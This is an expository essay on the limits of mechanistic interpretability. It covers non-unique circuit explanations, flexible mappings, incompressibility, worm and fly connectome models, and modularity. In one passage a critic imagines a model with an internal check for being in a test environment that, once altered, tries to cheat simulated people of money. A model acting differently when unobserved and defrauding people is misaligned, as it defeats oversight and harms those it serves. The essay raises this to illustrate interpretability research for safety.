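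Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network and the formula agree. They kept only placements that scored 100 per cent and found 159, including some for each formula. This is a stricter test than running a circuit by itself, because it involves experiments on the whole network, but it still didn't single out one algorithm or location.

Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the method that starts from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts from algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. These counts are too low because the team searched only the sparser circuits.

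Some of these counts overstate how many different explanations there are, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they use the same algorithm and differ only in which neurons carry it out. Training a network on several gates at once also reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had fewer spare neurons. A language model uses its neurons for a vast number of tasks, so it may leave less room for alternative explanations than a network that does only one.

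Méloux and colleagues accept that their toy networks differ greatly from language models, but say that anyone who expects the problem to vanish in larger networks should show why. They also tested one bigger network, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't list the circuits in its wide early layers, but found 3,209 working circuits in its narrow last layers, each of which could follow any valid circuit in the early layers. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one circuit in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

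### Mappings that fit anything

To test an explanation, a researcher needs a mapping, such as "B is above zero when both switches are up", between the network's activations and the explanation's variables. Most researchers allow only linear mappings, in which each variable corresponds to one or more directions in activation space. Distributed alignment search, the method that found a misleading direction in GPT-2 small, works this way. But many researchers now think that networks store some features in non-linear ways, and causal abstraction, the formal theory of matching networks to algorithms, doesn't require linear mappings.

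*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this restriction, and under a few assumptions, some mapping perfectly matches any network to any algorithm for the task it performs. The two main assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input, and that every layer has some state that would produce each possible answer. Roughly, a flexible enough mapping can work out the input from the activations, run the algorithm itself, and set the layer to a state that produces the algorithm's answer. A perfect score is therefore no evidence about the network, because the mapping may be what runs the algorithm.

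Such mappings can also be found in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to say whether two pairs of inputs were alike, meaning that both pairs matched or neither did. With linear mappings, two of the algorithms they tried fit the network much less well in the third layer, which a researcher might take as a clue to where the network does its computing. With flexible mappings, this drop disappeared. Flexible mappings could even fit one of the algorithms to an untrained network with random weights in over 80 per cent of swaps.

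They tested the name task studied in GPT-2 small, in which the model must identify the recipient of a gift, on Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learn to do the task. Their candidate algorithm checks the order of the names and picks the right one. Flexible mappings matched it to all four sizes, and the match was perfect when the models had random weights. A researcher who looked only at the score would have concluded that an untrained network contains the algorithm.

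The experiments fell short of what the theorem predicts. For one of the algorithms for comparing pairs, accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent, the same as guessing, whichever mapping the researchers used. They suspect their mapping was too small. On the name task, a mapping trained on some names failed on sentences with different names, so the perfect scores probably came from memorising facts about particular names. Full access makes it easy to test for this.

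### Ways to narrow the field

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear mappings. As Pythia-410M trained, the linear mapping's score rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, while the flexible mapping's score was near perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify the intuition that this favours linear mappings. The linear mapping also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may have learned part of the task itself. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear mappings when there is reason to think the features are linear, and otherwise weighing a mapping's accuracy against its complexity.

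An untrained copy of the network makes a useful control. If the search for an explanation succeeds just as well on random weights, the researcher should distrust the explanation. Running this control takes very little work, whereas a neuroscientist can't get an untrained copy of an adult brain.

Others want a stricter definition of a good explanation. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) say an explanation has explanatory faithfulness only if its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer, in addition to giving the same outputs. An account of the stairwell network that used C and D would fail this test if the network contained only A and B, even though it would give the same outputs. But someone still has to decide which activations correspond to which step, and a flexible mapping can make almost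 any steps match.

It may also help to count groups of equivalent explanations instead of individual ones. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) starts from the premise that circuits aren't unique and groups those that share an interpretation. This approach would presumably merge many of the 45,543 explanations of the tiny network into far fewer groups, though probably more than one.

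*Position* (2026) asks researchers to state the assumptions behind their causal claims. For activation patching, these include that the circuit contains every causal pathway and that the patch doesn't activate pathways that are normally dormant. Both assumptions can fail, the first because of backup heads like those in GPT-2 small, and the second because of misleading directions like those Makelov and colleagues found. Stating assumptions doesn't make an explanation right, but it helps other researchers see what to check.

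Networks whose algorithm is known in advance provide a more direct test. *Tracr* (2023) describes a program that translates human-readable code into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Researchers can then test whether their methods recover the code from the weights, as Conmy and colleagues did with two compiled networks.

Compiled networks are unlike trained ones, and nobody expects to write a full language model as code. *InterpBench* (2024) tries to close part of the gap. It contains 85 transformers trained to make chosen attention heads and MLPs play the parts of a known program. It also includes a transformer with 6 layers and 4 heads per layer that follows a simplified version of the name circuit.

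These benchmarks can reveal that a method gives wrong answers. But Lindsay's objection to known answers applies to them too, since people wrote the programs and included only the kinds of mechanism that people think of. A method could recover all 85 and still miss a strange mechanism in a large model. Researchers therefore also need predictions about ordinary networks, though these are weaker evidence because other explanations may predict the same thing.

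### Does a short explanation exist?

Even a unique explanation might be too long for anyone to understand. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. Experts understand the code well, have all the weights and can run any experiment on them, but still can't say how the network tells a cat from a dog.

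Lillicrap and Kording think the reason is that some skills can't be compressed into a short description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player needs only three rules to never lose. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go at a high level, despite a long tradition of instructional books. Each rule helps a little, but a player who has learned a few still has a great deal to learn. Recognising objects seems closer to Go. At the time, researchers couldn't readily shrink networks for ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, below about 100,000 parameters. Reading that many numbers aloud at one a second would take more than a day and wouldn't explain how the network recognises objects.

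Lillicrap and Kording trace this to the world the network learns about. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. No principle yields these facts, so a system that knows them has to store them. They also reject a popular comparison with gases, which physicists describe by temperature and pressure without tracking each atom. Gas atoms are interchangeable, and their past soon stops mattering, whereas each neuron may be unique and carry effects of the animal's whole life. They advise neuroscientists to study how brains learn instead of what brains have learned.

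*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a commentary by Hendrycks and Hiscott in AI Frontiers, applies similar reasoning to current models. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind fills perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte and so over a billion times smaller. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if a paragraph captured what the model does, engineers could probably build a far smaller model that did the same. A summary can describe the main patterns, but it leaves out the rare and often dangerous cases where no simple rule works.

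A model's size alone doesn't prove that it has no short description. A table of the products of all pairs of numbers below 10,000 has 100 million entries and takes up about 400 MB, but one sentence describes it completely. A telephone directory of the same size has no short equivalent, though one sentence can explain how to use it. Large models probably contain both kinds of material. The small network that Nanda studied looked like a table of sums until he found that it used trigonometry to compute them, while GPT-3's information about millions of people is more like a directory. Nobody knows the proportions in a large model, and this is the main disagreement between the two sides. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the idea that people can understand the algorithms networks learn as a conjecture, and think the field can't succeed if it is false.

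The commentary instead proposes looking for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthening or suppressing them, for example to make a model more honest. This also requires reading and altering activations. Full access would therefore still be valuable if the compression argument were right, but researchers would use it more to monitor and steer models than to explain them. Lillicrap and Kording likewise have no doubt that an ImageNet network is far easier to understand than a human brain, but they doubt that this makes it possible to understand.

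### Exact predictions and coarse ones

The biologist in the 2022 forum exchange relied on computational irreducibility, which raises a different difficulty. An astronomer can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without working through every day in between, but an ecologist has no such shortcut for a forest, because the species keep changing one another's circumstances and new situations arise. The biologist expected an advanced AI system acting in the world to resemble the forest, and thought the best way to find out what it would do was to run it there.

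This is no obstacle for a single prompt, since anyone with the weights can run a copy and see the answer. The argument matters when researchers can't reproduce the environment in advance. Even then, it doesn't rule out explaining events afterwards, as ecologists can often work out why a population collapsed. The biologist also acknowledged that simple models can make reliable but limited predictions. One example is Fisher's principle, which explains why most species that reproduce sexually have about as many sons as daughters but doesn't predict the sex of any particular animal.

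The critic who replied that safety may need only coarse predictions gave the example of researchers who find a computation inside a model that seems to check whether the model is still in a test environment. When they change its result, the model starts trying to cheat simulated people out of their money. The researchers would have learned something important, even if they couldn't predict a single sentence the model writes. He called this scenario unrealistically optimistic, but said that irreducibility doesn't rule it out.

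| Argument | Goal it threatens | Goal it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Many explanations fit the same network | Naming the one algorithm the network uses | Predicting and changing its answers on the kinds of input already tested |
| A flexible mapping fits almost any algorithm | Proving an explanation by its score alone | Explanations with simple mappings that also work on new kinds of input |
| Some skills have no short description | Understanding a whole large model at once | Explaining one behaviour, or how the model looks up what it has stored |
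| Nothing predicts the system faster than running it | Forecasting every action in a world nobody can reproduce | Broad forecasts, and explanations after the event |

The coarse reply works better against irreducibility and the lack of a short description than against the problem of many explanations, because a coarse account can be wrong in a way that matters. Suppose a chatbot answers questions correctly, either because it reports what its training text supports or because it reports what the user seems to believe. Both explanations predict the same answers whenever the user is right, so tests written by well-informed researchers might never distinguish them. With full access, a researcher who has thought of both can write prompts from mistaken users, patch the part that seems to represent the user's opinion, and probably settle the question in an afternoon. If she has thought of only the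 first, she won't discover the second just by looking at the recordings.

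## What did biology learn when its data became nearly complete?

The argument from full access assumes that biology is slow mainly because data is hard to get. If so, understanding should have jumped wherever biologists got nearly all the data they wanted. They have come closest in two small animals, with a nearly complete map of the connections in a worm's nervous system and a map of the connections among more than 125,000 neurons in a fruit fly's brain.

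### The worm's wiring

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, which are the same in every worm, so biologists have named each one. In 1986 a team published the worm's connectome, which took 15 years to make according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025). *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* notes that this map had a major gap in the nerve cord along the belly, and that earlier attempts to fill it had assumed, without justification, that a few traced neurons were typical of others. Biologists now have about ten maps of the worm's brain or its main bundle of nerve fibres and two of the whole animal, all from different individuals, which is more than they have for any other species.

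The map of the worm's wiring has helped biologists design experiments and work out how some sensations lead to movements. It also got many individual connections right. For example, it shows many synapses from the neuron AVE onto AVA, both of which are involved in moving backward, and AVA responded when researchers stimulated AVE. But Emmons writes in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* (2024) that after decades of research based on the wiring, the circuits behind the worm's behaviour are still incompletely described and the functions of many neurons are unknown.

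A wiring map is much less complete than a file of weights, so this is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that data is the bottleneck. The map shows which neurons connect and through how many synapses, but Olah pointed out that it doesn't show how strong a connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. It also doesn't show how fast a connection acts, and some neurons in mammals both excite and inhibit.

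### Stimulating one neuron at a time

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues measured these effects directly. They engineered worms whose neurons fire when light hits them and glow when active. They held each worm still under a microscope, stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds, and recorded the other neurons in the head. Recording 113 worms for up to 40 minutes each gave them data on 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, stimulating one neuron reliably changed the other's activity.

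A signal can reach a neuron by several routes, but synapse counts describe only the direct one, so Randi and colleagues had to simulate the whole network to derive predictions from the connectome. They took the strength of each connection from its number of synapses, its sign from gene expression, and its speed from common assumptions. They then stimulated the simulated neurons and compared the responses with those of the real neurons.

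Neuron pairs with a stronger predicted response tended to have a stronger measured one, but the agreement was poor overall. The simulation's R² was below 0, which means its predictions were worse than guessing the average response every time. Many directly connected neurons had no detectable effect on each other, and some pairs with almost no predicted response had a large measured one.

To test whether wrong strengths and signs alone explained the simulation's errors, Randi and colleagues had a program choose the strengths and signs that best fitted their measurements, using only the connections on the map. The simulation then matched the measurements better, but still poorly, so the map was probably missing some routes.

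Neurons can also signal without synapses, by releasing chemicals such as neuropeptides that drift through the tissue to other cells. A neuron called RID has few outgoing connections, all of them weak. The simulation predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it, but all three responded strongly. These responses shrank or disappeared in mutant worms with a defect in this kind of release. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only in this way, and they expect there are more. Signaling in the mutants matched the wiring better overall than in normal worms, though still poorly, so drifting chemicals account for only part of the mismatch.

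These results favour the view that missing data holds biology back. They also suggest that network researchers are better off than the worm's example implies, because they already have most of the information missing from the worm's map. The weights give the strength and sign of every connection. Units affect each other only through calculations in the program, so there is no equivalent of the chemicals that carry signals between neurons outside the wiring. A network also gives the same response to the same input each time, whereas the worms' responses varied in size, timing and even sign between trials and animals.

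Experiments on worms are also far slower than experiments on neural networks. At one stimulation every 30 seconds, 113 worms allow at most 9,040 stimulations. A computer running a neural network 100 times a second could do that many experiments in 90 seconds. Randi and colleagues say researchers will need to stimulate several neurons at once to learn how neurons act in combination. The 188 neurons in the head form 17,578 pairs. Stimulating each pair once would take six days of recording and about 220 worms, and one trial per pair wouldn't be enough because responses vary so much. At 100 runs a second, testing every pair of attention heads in GPT-2 small takes less than two minutes.

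Randi and colleagues also tested how well their measurements predict which neurons tend to be active together in an unstimulated worm. Synapse counts alone predicted this badly, the simulation did better but still fairly poorly, and the measured responses did best. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* likewise found that groups of neurons from a simulation based on the wiring differ meaningfully from the groups in the atlas, though the two studies cover different sets of neurons.

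Better data gave better predictions, but it hasn't yet explained how the worm decides what to do, and it would be unfair to expect that so soon. The worms couldn't move during the recordings, so the atlas probably can't settle how worms behave. The genetic changes had also made the worms unhealthy. When free to move, they crawled at about 0.02 millimetres a second on the drug that switches on the light-sensitive proteins, compared with 0.15 for normal worms.

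### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The fly's brain has about 400 times as many neurons as the worm, and researchers built working models from its wiring soon after the map appeared. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons with very simple rules:

1. Every neuron starts at a resting voltage of −52 millivolts.
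2. When a neuron fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of each neuron it connects to, in proportion to the number of synapses between them. The direction depends on which chemical the neuron probably releases.
3. The voltage leaks back towards −52 unless more input arrives.
4. A neuron that reaches −45 millivolts fires and returns to −52.

The researchers took almost everything from the map or from earlier studies and adjusted only one number, the effect of a single synapse, which was the same for the whole brain.

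The researchers tested the model on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. Stimulating the simulated sugar-sensing neurons at 100 hertz made MN9 fire in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only 1 run out of 100, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

They then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and checked whether the proboscis moved.

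| Model's prediction | Proboscis moved | Proboscis didn't move |
|---|---|---|
| Should move (11 types) | 10 | 1 |
| Shouldn't move (95 types) | 4 | 91 |

The model correctly predicted whether a neuron type would move the proboscis for 101 of the 106 types (95 per cent). Always predicting "no movement" would have been right 87 per cent of the time, because most of the types do not move it. A more informative result is that the model found 10 of the 14 types that do, with one false alarm. Across all 164 predictions that the researchers could test, 91 per cent were correct, or 84 per cent excluding this experiment.

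The model also led to a discovery about a group of taste neurons called Ir94e, which earlier work had suggested attract flies to low levels of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding unless the sugar signal was strong. Shiu and colleagues activated them in real flies and saw the same effect. Bitter-sensing neurons stopped flies from eating even concentrated sugar, as the model had also predicted.

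A second success shows why a simulation can do better than reading the map. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect to a neuron that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. In the model only the first group excited it, and recordings from flies matched this result, though a biologist looking at the map would probably have expected both to. The second group also excites three other neurons that seem to inhibit the grooming neuron, and silencing these three in the simulation made the grooming neuron respond to the second group. Nobody had yet tried this in a fly.

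Two of the failures also have plausible explanations. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis but did nothing in the model. Phantom probably inhibits a neuron that inhibits another neuron, which drives feeding. Every simulated neuron is silent until something excites it, so there was no inhibition for Phantom to remove. Another cell type, Usnea, matters for feeding in real flies but not in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspected that it uses neuropeptides. In Usnea alone, they suppressed a gene that flies need to process neuropeptides, and feeding fell as it does when Usnea is silenced.

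The model leaves out features such as the shapes of neurons, direct electrical connections, spontaneous firing, and hunger and other internal states. Shiu and colleagues say it will do badly on circuits where these matter. They tested it on two circuits whose inputs and outputs biologists already knew, which helped. Earlier experiments had identified ten cell types that respond to sugar and can trigger feeding. In the model, all ten responded to sugar, but only eight could make MN9 fire.

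Researchers have also made correct predictions from fly wiring without such a head start. *Connectomes*, a review, describes a study of the nerve cord in which a map showed eight neurons contacting the large nerve fibres that trigger the fly's escape. Nobody had linked these neurons to escape, but the researchers predicted that they would affect it and confirmed by experiment that activating them makes the escape fibres easier to excite.

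### Adding what the circuit is for

Shiu and colleagues gave every synapse in the brain the same strength. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) instead found the missing values by training, much as developers train an artificial network.

Researchers modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They kept the known wiring fixed and fitted only the response speed and resting voltage of each cell type, and the strength of a single synapse for each pair of connected types. This left 734 numbers to find, compared with more than a million if they hadn't known the wiring. They used gradients to train the model to work out from video clips which way each part of the picture was moving, without using any recordings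 from real flies.

They trained 50 versions of the model and compared them with 26 earlier studies of flies. Some visual neurons respond to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer, and biologists already knew which change 32 cell types respond to. The typical prediction across the trained models was right for all 32. The models also correctly predicted that T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones, and that each of their subtypes prefers one direction.

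Both the wiring and the task mattered. When the researchers kept the wiring but chose the unknown values at random, the model still predicted which cells preferred brighter or dimmer light, but it predicted preferences for direction of motion poorly. When they trained it on the task but specified only which types of cell connect, not which individual cells, its predictions were poor.

Even with both, the training didn't settle on one answer. One T4 subtype, T4c, responds to upward motion in real flies. In the trained models it came out in three ways:

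| What T4c preferred in the model | Average error on the motion task |
|---|---|
| Upward motion, as in real flies | 5.297 |
| Downward motion | 5.316 |
| No direction | 5.357 |

The group of models whose T4c cells correctly preferred upward motion did best, but its error was less than half a per cent lower than that of the group whose T4c cells preferred downward motion. Méloux and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in tiny artificial networks, where many explanations fitted equally well. In the fly, though, a single measurement can rule out a whole group of models. The upward group also had the right light preferences in two of the cell types that feed T4c, while the downward group had those preferences swapped. A biologist who records only from T4c can therefore infer the light preferences of the other two types.

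Lappalainen and colleagues also tested how much it helps to know connection strengths. They built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, then assumed they had only a wiring map of each one, as a biologist might. They trained a new network with the same wiring on the same digits and checked whether its units behaved like those of the original.

| What they knew about the original network | Match when 10% of possible connections exist | Match when 80% exist |
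|---|---|---|
| Which units connect | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Which units connect, and roughly how strongly | Above 0.9 | Above 0.9 |

Researchers can learn a lot from a wiring map alone when a network has few connections, because there are fewer ways to do the task with them. They can learn much less from a map of a densely connected network, where almost everything depends on the strengths of the connections. Many layers of artificial networks connect every unit to every unit in the next layer, so a wiring map of them would be nearly worthless, but researchers have the exact strengths. Real brains are sparsely connected, which may be why the fly models work as well as they do with so much information missing.

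### How many neurons does a biologist need to record?

A biologist with a wiring map can also record some neurons and use the map to infer the activity of the rest. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied how many neurons must be recorded. An artificial network, the "teacher", stood in for a brain. A second network, the "student", had the same connections but not the properties of the teacher's individual neurons, such as how readily each one responds. They trained the student to reproduce the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked its predictions for the others.

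A small number of recorded neurons was enough to predict the rest well above chance, but only when the wiring was known. This held for several networks, including two based on real wiring, one for movement in fly larvae and one for the sense of direction in adult flies.

The number of recordings required depended on the dimensionality of the activity, which is roughly how many independent patterns it contains, rather than on the number of neurons. If a thousand neurons all rise and fall together, there is only one pattern, and you can learn a lot about the other 999 by recording one. If they follow ten patterns in different mixtures, you need more recordings, but far fewer than a thousand. This helps neuroscientists, who will never record every neuron in a large brain. They can also use Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory to estimate which neurons are most worth recording.

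The student differed from its teacher only in the values the researchers had hidden, an advantage a biologist doesn't have. A real brain may use signals that the model leaves out, such as the worm's drifting neuropeptides, so a model that fits the recorded neurons perfectly could still give wrong predictions for the others. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) propose building detailed brain simulations from measurements of both wiring and activity, but they think such simulations are probably many years away.

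### Missing data or missing theory?

Results from the worm and the fly give some support to both sides of the argument over whether missing data held biology back. Those who think it did can point out that predictions improved each time researchers added data of the right kind. In the worm, measured responses gave better predictions than the wiring. In the simulated brains, knowing the connection strengths mattered more than knowing which neurons were connected. The models failed mostly where biologists already knew something was missing. Anyone with a neural network's weights has the connection strengths, the exact behaviour of every unit and a way to check any prediction in seconds, so much of what delayed the worm's biologists wouldn't delay them.

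But a researcher can have the data without knowing what a circuit is for. Lappalainen and colleagues knew from decades of experiments that the cells they modelled detect motion, and they had to build that knowledge into the training. Shiu and colleagues knew which neurons taste sugar and which one lifts the proboscis. With a language model, researchers know that the overall task is to predict the next token, but not what any particular part contributes to it.

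Biologists can try to work out what neurons do from how they are wired. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) predicted that six types of cell in the fly's visual system respond to the orientation of edges and help the fly see shapes. These predictions still need testing in flies, whereas a researcher could test similar ones in an artificial neural network the same day. Seung expects that researchers will commonly know far more about a nervous system's structure than about its function, as people who study artificial networks already do.

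Researchers can also draw opposite conclusions from the same map. Some analyses of the fly connectome found short paths between almost any two neurons, suggesting that signals travel easily across the whole brain. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* found that activity is best described by small, independent groups of neurons, so stimulating one group has little effect on neurons outside it. According to the paper, experiments will have to settle how far signals spread. Both sides know exactly what they would measure, so the dispute is about missing data.

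Poor data can also lead to poor theories, and Lindsay gives an example from neuroscience. For decades neuroscientists could record only one neuron at a time, so they studied what each neuron responds to and assumed that a neuron with a strong, specific preference must be important. Researchers later tested this assumption on artificial networks, where they could see every unit and check its effect on performance. Strong preferences mattered much less than neuroscientists had supposed, and networks with more of them sometimes performed worse.

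If Lindsay is right, biology lacks some of its theory because it lacked data for decades, and better instruments will take a while to fix that. Neural network researchers also began by asking what a single neuron detects, but they could quickly find out that many neurons respond to several unrelated things because they could look at all of them.

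## Are neural networks less modular than brains, and can that be changed?

Seeing that a neuron responds to several unrelated things doesn't explain what it does. Understanding a network would be much easier if it divided into parts that researchers could study one at a time. A common reply to the argument from full access is that brains divide in this way and artificial networks mostly don't, so researchers have better access to artificial networks but find them harder to study in parts.

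### Why separate parts help

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gives the example of a building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperatures within each room even out in a few hours, but the rooms take days to match each other. During those first hours, someone can work out what is happening in one room while ignoring the others. After that, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the temperature of the whole building. Simon calls a system like this nearly decomposable, meaning that each part behaves almost independently in the short run and depends on the others in the long run only through something like their average.

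Separate parts also make searching much faster. Simon imagines a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief who tries combinations at random needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can set them one by one in about 500 attempts.

Researchers can't test the removal of every possible group of attention heads from GPT-2 small, because its 144 heads have 2^144 subsets. If the heads fell into 12 groups of 12, and no group affected another, each group would have 4,096 subsets, or 49,152 in all. A computer making 100 runs a second would test them in about eight minutes. Full access to the network makes each experiment fast, but the number of experiments would be manageable only if the network divided into independent groups like these.

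### A score for modularity

To compare brains with artificial networks, researchers need a way to measure how well a network divides. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, points out that it isn't enough to look for groups with few connections between them, since putting everything into one group leaves no connections between groups at all. A good division has fewer connections between groups than chance would produce. His score, called modularity and written Q, is

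Q = (connections inside groups − number expected inside groups by chance) / all connections

If a network has m connections and the members of a group have d connection ends in total, we would expect d²/4m connections inside the group by chance. Two triangles joined by one connection have seven connections in all and 14 ends, seven in each triangle. By chance, we would expect 49/28 = 1.75 connections inside each triangle, or 3.5 in both. The triangles actually contain six, so the modularity score is (6 − 3.5)/7, or about 0.36.

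| Division of the six points | Connections inside groups | Expected by chance | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two triangles | 6 | 3.5 | 0.36 |
| One end of the bridge moved to the other triangle | 5 | 4.1 | 0.12 |
| Everything in one group | 7 | 7 | 0 |

A network's modularity is the score of its best division. Finding that division is probably NP-hard, according to Newman, but approximate methods work well. He tested his on the friendships in a university karate club that later split in two after a dispute, and it divided the members into exactly the two factions.

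The modularity score Q has to be modified for ordinary artificial networks, because it is 0 whenever every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. Suppose four units each connect to all four units in the next layer, and we divide the eight units into two halves with two from each layer. Eight of the 16 connections lie inside the halves, which is the number expected by chance, so Q is 0. But we can count the size of each weight instead of counting each connection once. If the weights inside the halves have size 9 and those between them have size 1, the total is 80, of which 72 lies inside the halves and 40 would be expected there by chance. Q is then (72 − 40)/80 = 0.4. We can calculate this for an artificial network because we have its weights, but a biologist with only a wiring map couldn't.

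### Why evolution might produce modules

Simon's explanation for modules in nature is a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. When the phone rings, an unfinished assembly falls to pieces. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora builds stable pieces of ten parts, combines ten of those into a larger piece, and combines ten of the larger pieces into a watch, which makes 111 small assemblies. If there is a 1 per cent chance of a call each time a watchmaker adds a part, the average number of additions needed to finish an assembly of n parts is

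(0.99^−n − 1) / 0.01

For Tempus this comes to about 2.3 million additions per watch. Hora needs about 10.6 additions for each small assembly and 1,170 for a watch, so he finishes a watch about 2,000 times faster. Simon's own rougher estimate was 4,000, and he told readers not to take the figure seriously. He concluded that the complex systems we find in nature tend to consist of stable subassemblies because systems without them haven't had time to evolve.

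Simon's argument gives no reason to expect modules in a trained artificial network, because training has no equivalent of the phone calls that interrupt his watchmakers. Each training step adjusts all the weights a little, and a half-trained network doesn't fall apart when training stops.

Another theory is that organisms become modular because their goals change. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, describe simulations in which the goal changes over time but each new goal has the same sub-problems as the old ones. Modules can then emerge without anyone selecting for them, and evolution can go much faster than under a constant goal. Kashtan and colleagues also solve a simplified model with equations, and it suggests a mechanism for the speed-up. Bacteria whose environments change more often have more modular metabolic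 networks, which gives the theory some support. But biologists don't know how many natural environments change while keeping the same sub-problems, or whether they change often enough to make organisms modular.

*Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* simulated hosts and parasites with an alternating target. Modularity didn't increase under any settings, even when only half of the relevant genes took part in the contest.

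### The cost of a connection

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested a simpler idea, that modules are a by-product of limiting connections. An animal has to build, maintain and power each nerve fibre, and signals take time to travel along it. Studies of nervous systems suggest that evolution has kept the total length of these fibres low.

They evolved small simulated networks with eight inputs, like an eight-pixel eye. Each network had to detect whether there was an object on both the left and the right half of the picture, and the simulation tested it on all 256 possible pictures. Randomly altered copies of the better networks made up the next generation. In one set of 50 trials, selection depended only on the share of correct answers. In the other set, it also favoured shorter connections, though only a quarter of the time. After 25,000 generations,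 the networks in the two sets looked very different.

| | Selection for performance only | Selection for performance and low connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials with left and right inputs in separate modules | None | 56% |
| Typical share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt when the task changed from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
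| Generations to adapt to the opposite change | 222.5 | 12 |

The networks penalized for their connections also did better at the task, perhaps because they had fewer connections to get right. Penalizing the number of connections instead of their length gave similar results. Modularity rose even on a problem that needed information from all eight pixels at once, though it stayed lower than on the problem with two halves. In a follow-up, *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found that penalizing connections also leads modules to form a hierarchy, and that networks without the penalty didn't become hierarchical even when the task was.

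Clune and colleagues also searched for the best-performing network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. The results showed why selecting for performance alone doesn't produce modules. Many non-modular networks with high connection costs already got every picture right, so becoming more modular could not improve their performance.

Training an artificial network usually rewards performance, and a useless connection adds no computation, because the hardware multiplies by every weight anyway. I would therefore be surprised if ordinary training produced tidy modules by itself. This inference is tentative, because Clune's networks were tiny and evolved by random mutation, whereas large models are trained with gradients.

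Whether simulated evolution produces modules also depends on how mutations work. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013) found in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* that the usual rule, which adds a random number to a connection's strength, produces modules only in special situations.

### Are brains easier to read?

In a forum essay, an optimist about interpretability argues that brains must be much more interpretable than artificial networks, because neuroscientists found the brain's reward signal with crude tools. In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner found that a current through certain regions of a rat's brain acted as a reward, and in 1963 Robert Heath reported similar results in people. The essayist compares this to studying a collection of alien AI systems that can't be copied, paused or rerun, using 1960s technology and only ten electrodes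 per system, each much larger than the circuits around it. Few people would expect to find the systems' reward signal under those conditions. The essayist concludes that people who try to build interpretable networks should be able to make them more interpretable than brains, since evolution didn't select for interpretability.

In the experiment, neuroscientists found a place where a crude intervention has a predictable effect, but this does not come close to explaining how the brain computes reward. Researchers can now do the same thing in neural networks. Mineault and colleagues describe a version of Anthropic's Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers turned up one learned feature, and they call this kind of steering surprisingly effective at guiding models towards desirable behaviour. These results weaken the contrast drawn in the essay.

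The essay also suggests dropout as one reason networks might be more tangled than brains. If training switches off a random 10 per cent of neurons at a time, a network that stores "tree" in one neuron loses the concept a tenth of the time. If three neurons each store it, all three are off only one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), so training favours spreading the concept out. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, though, since McGrath and colleagues found parts compensating for one another in a model trained without it.

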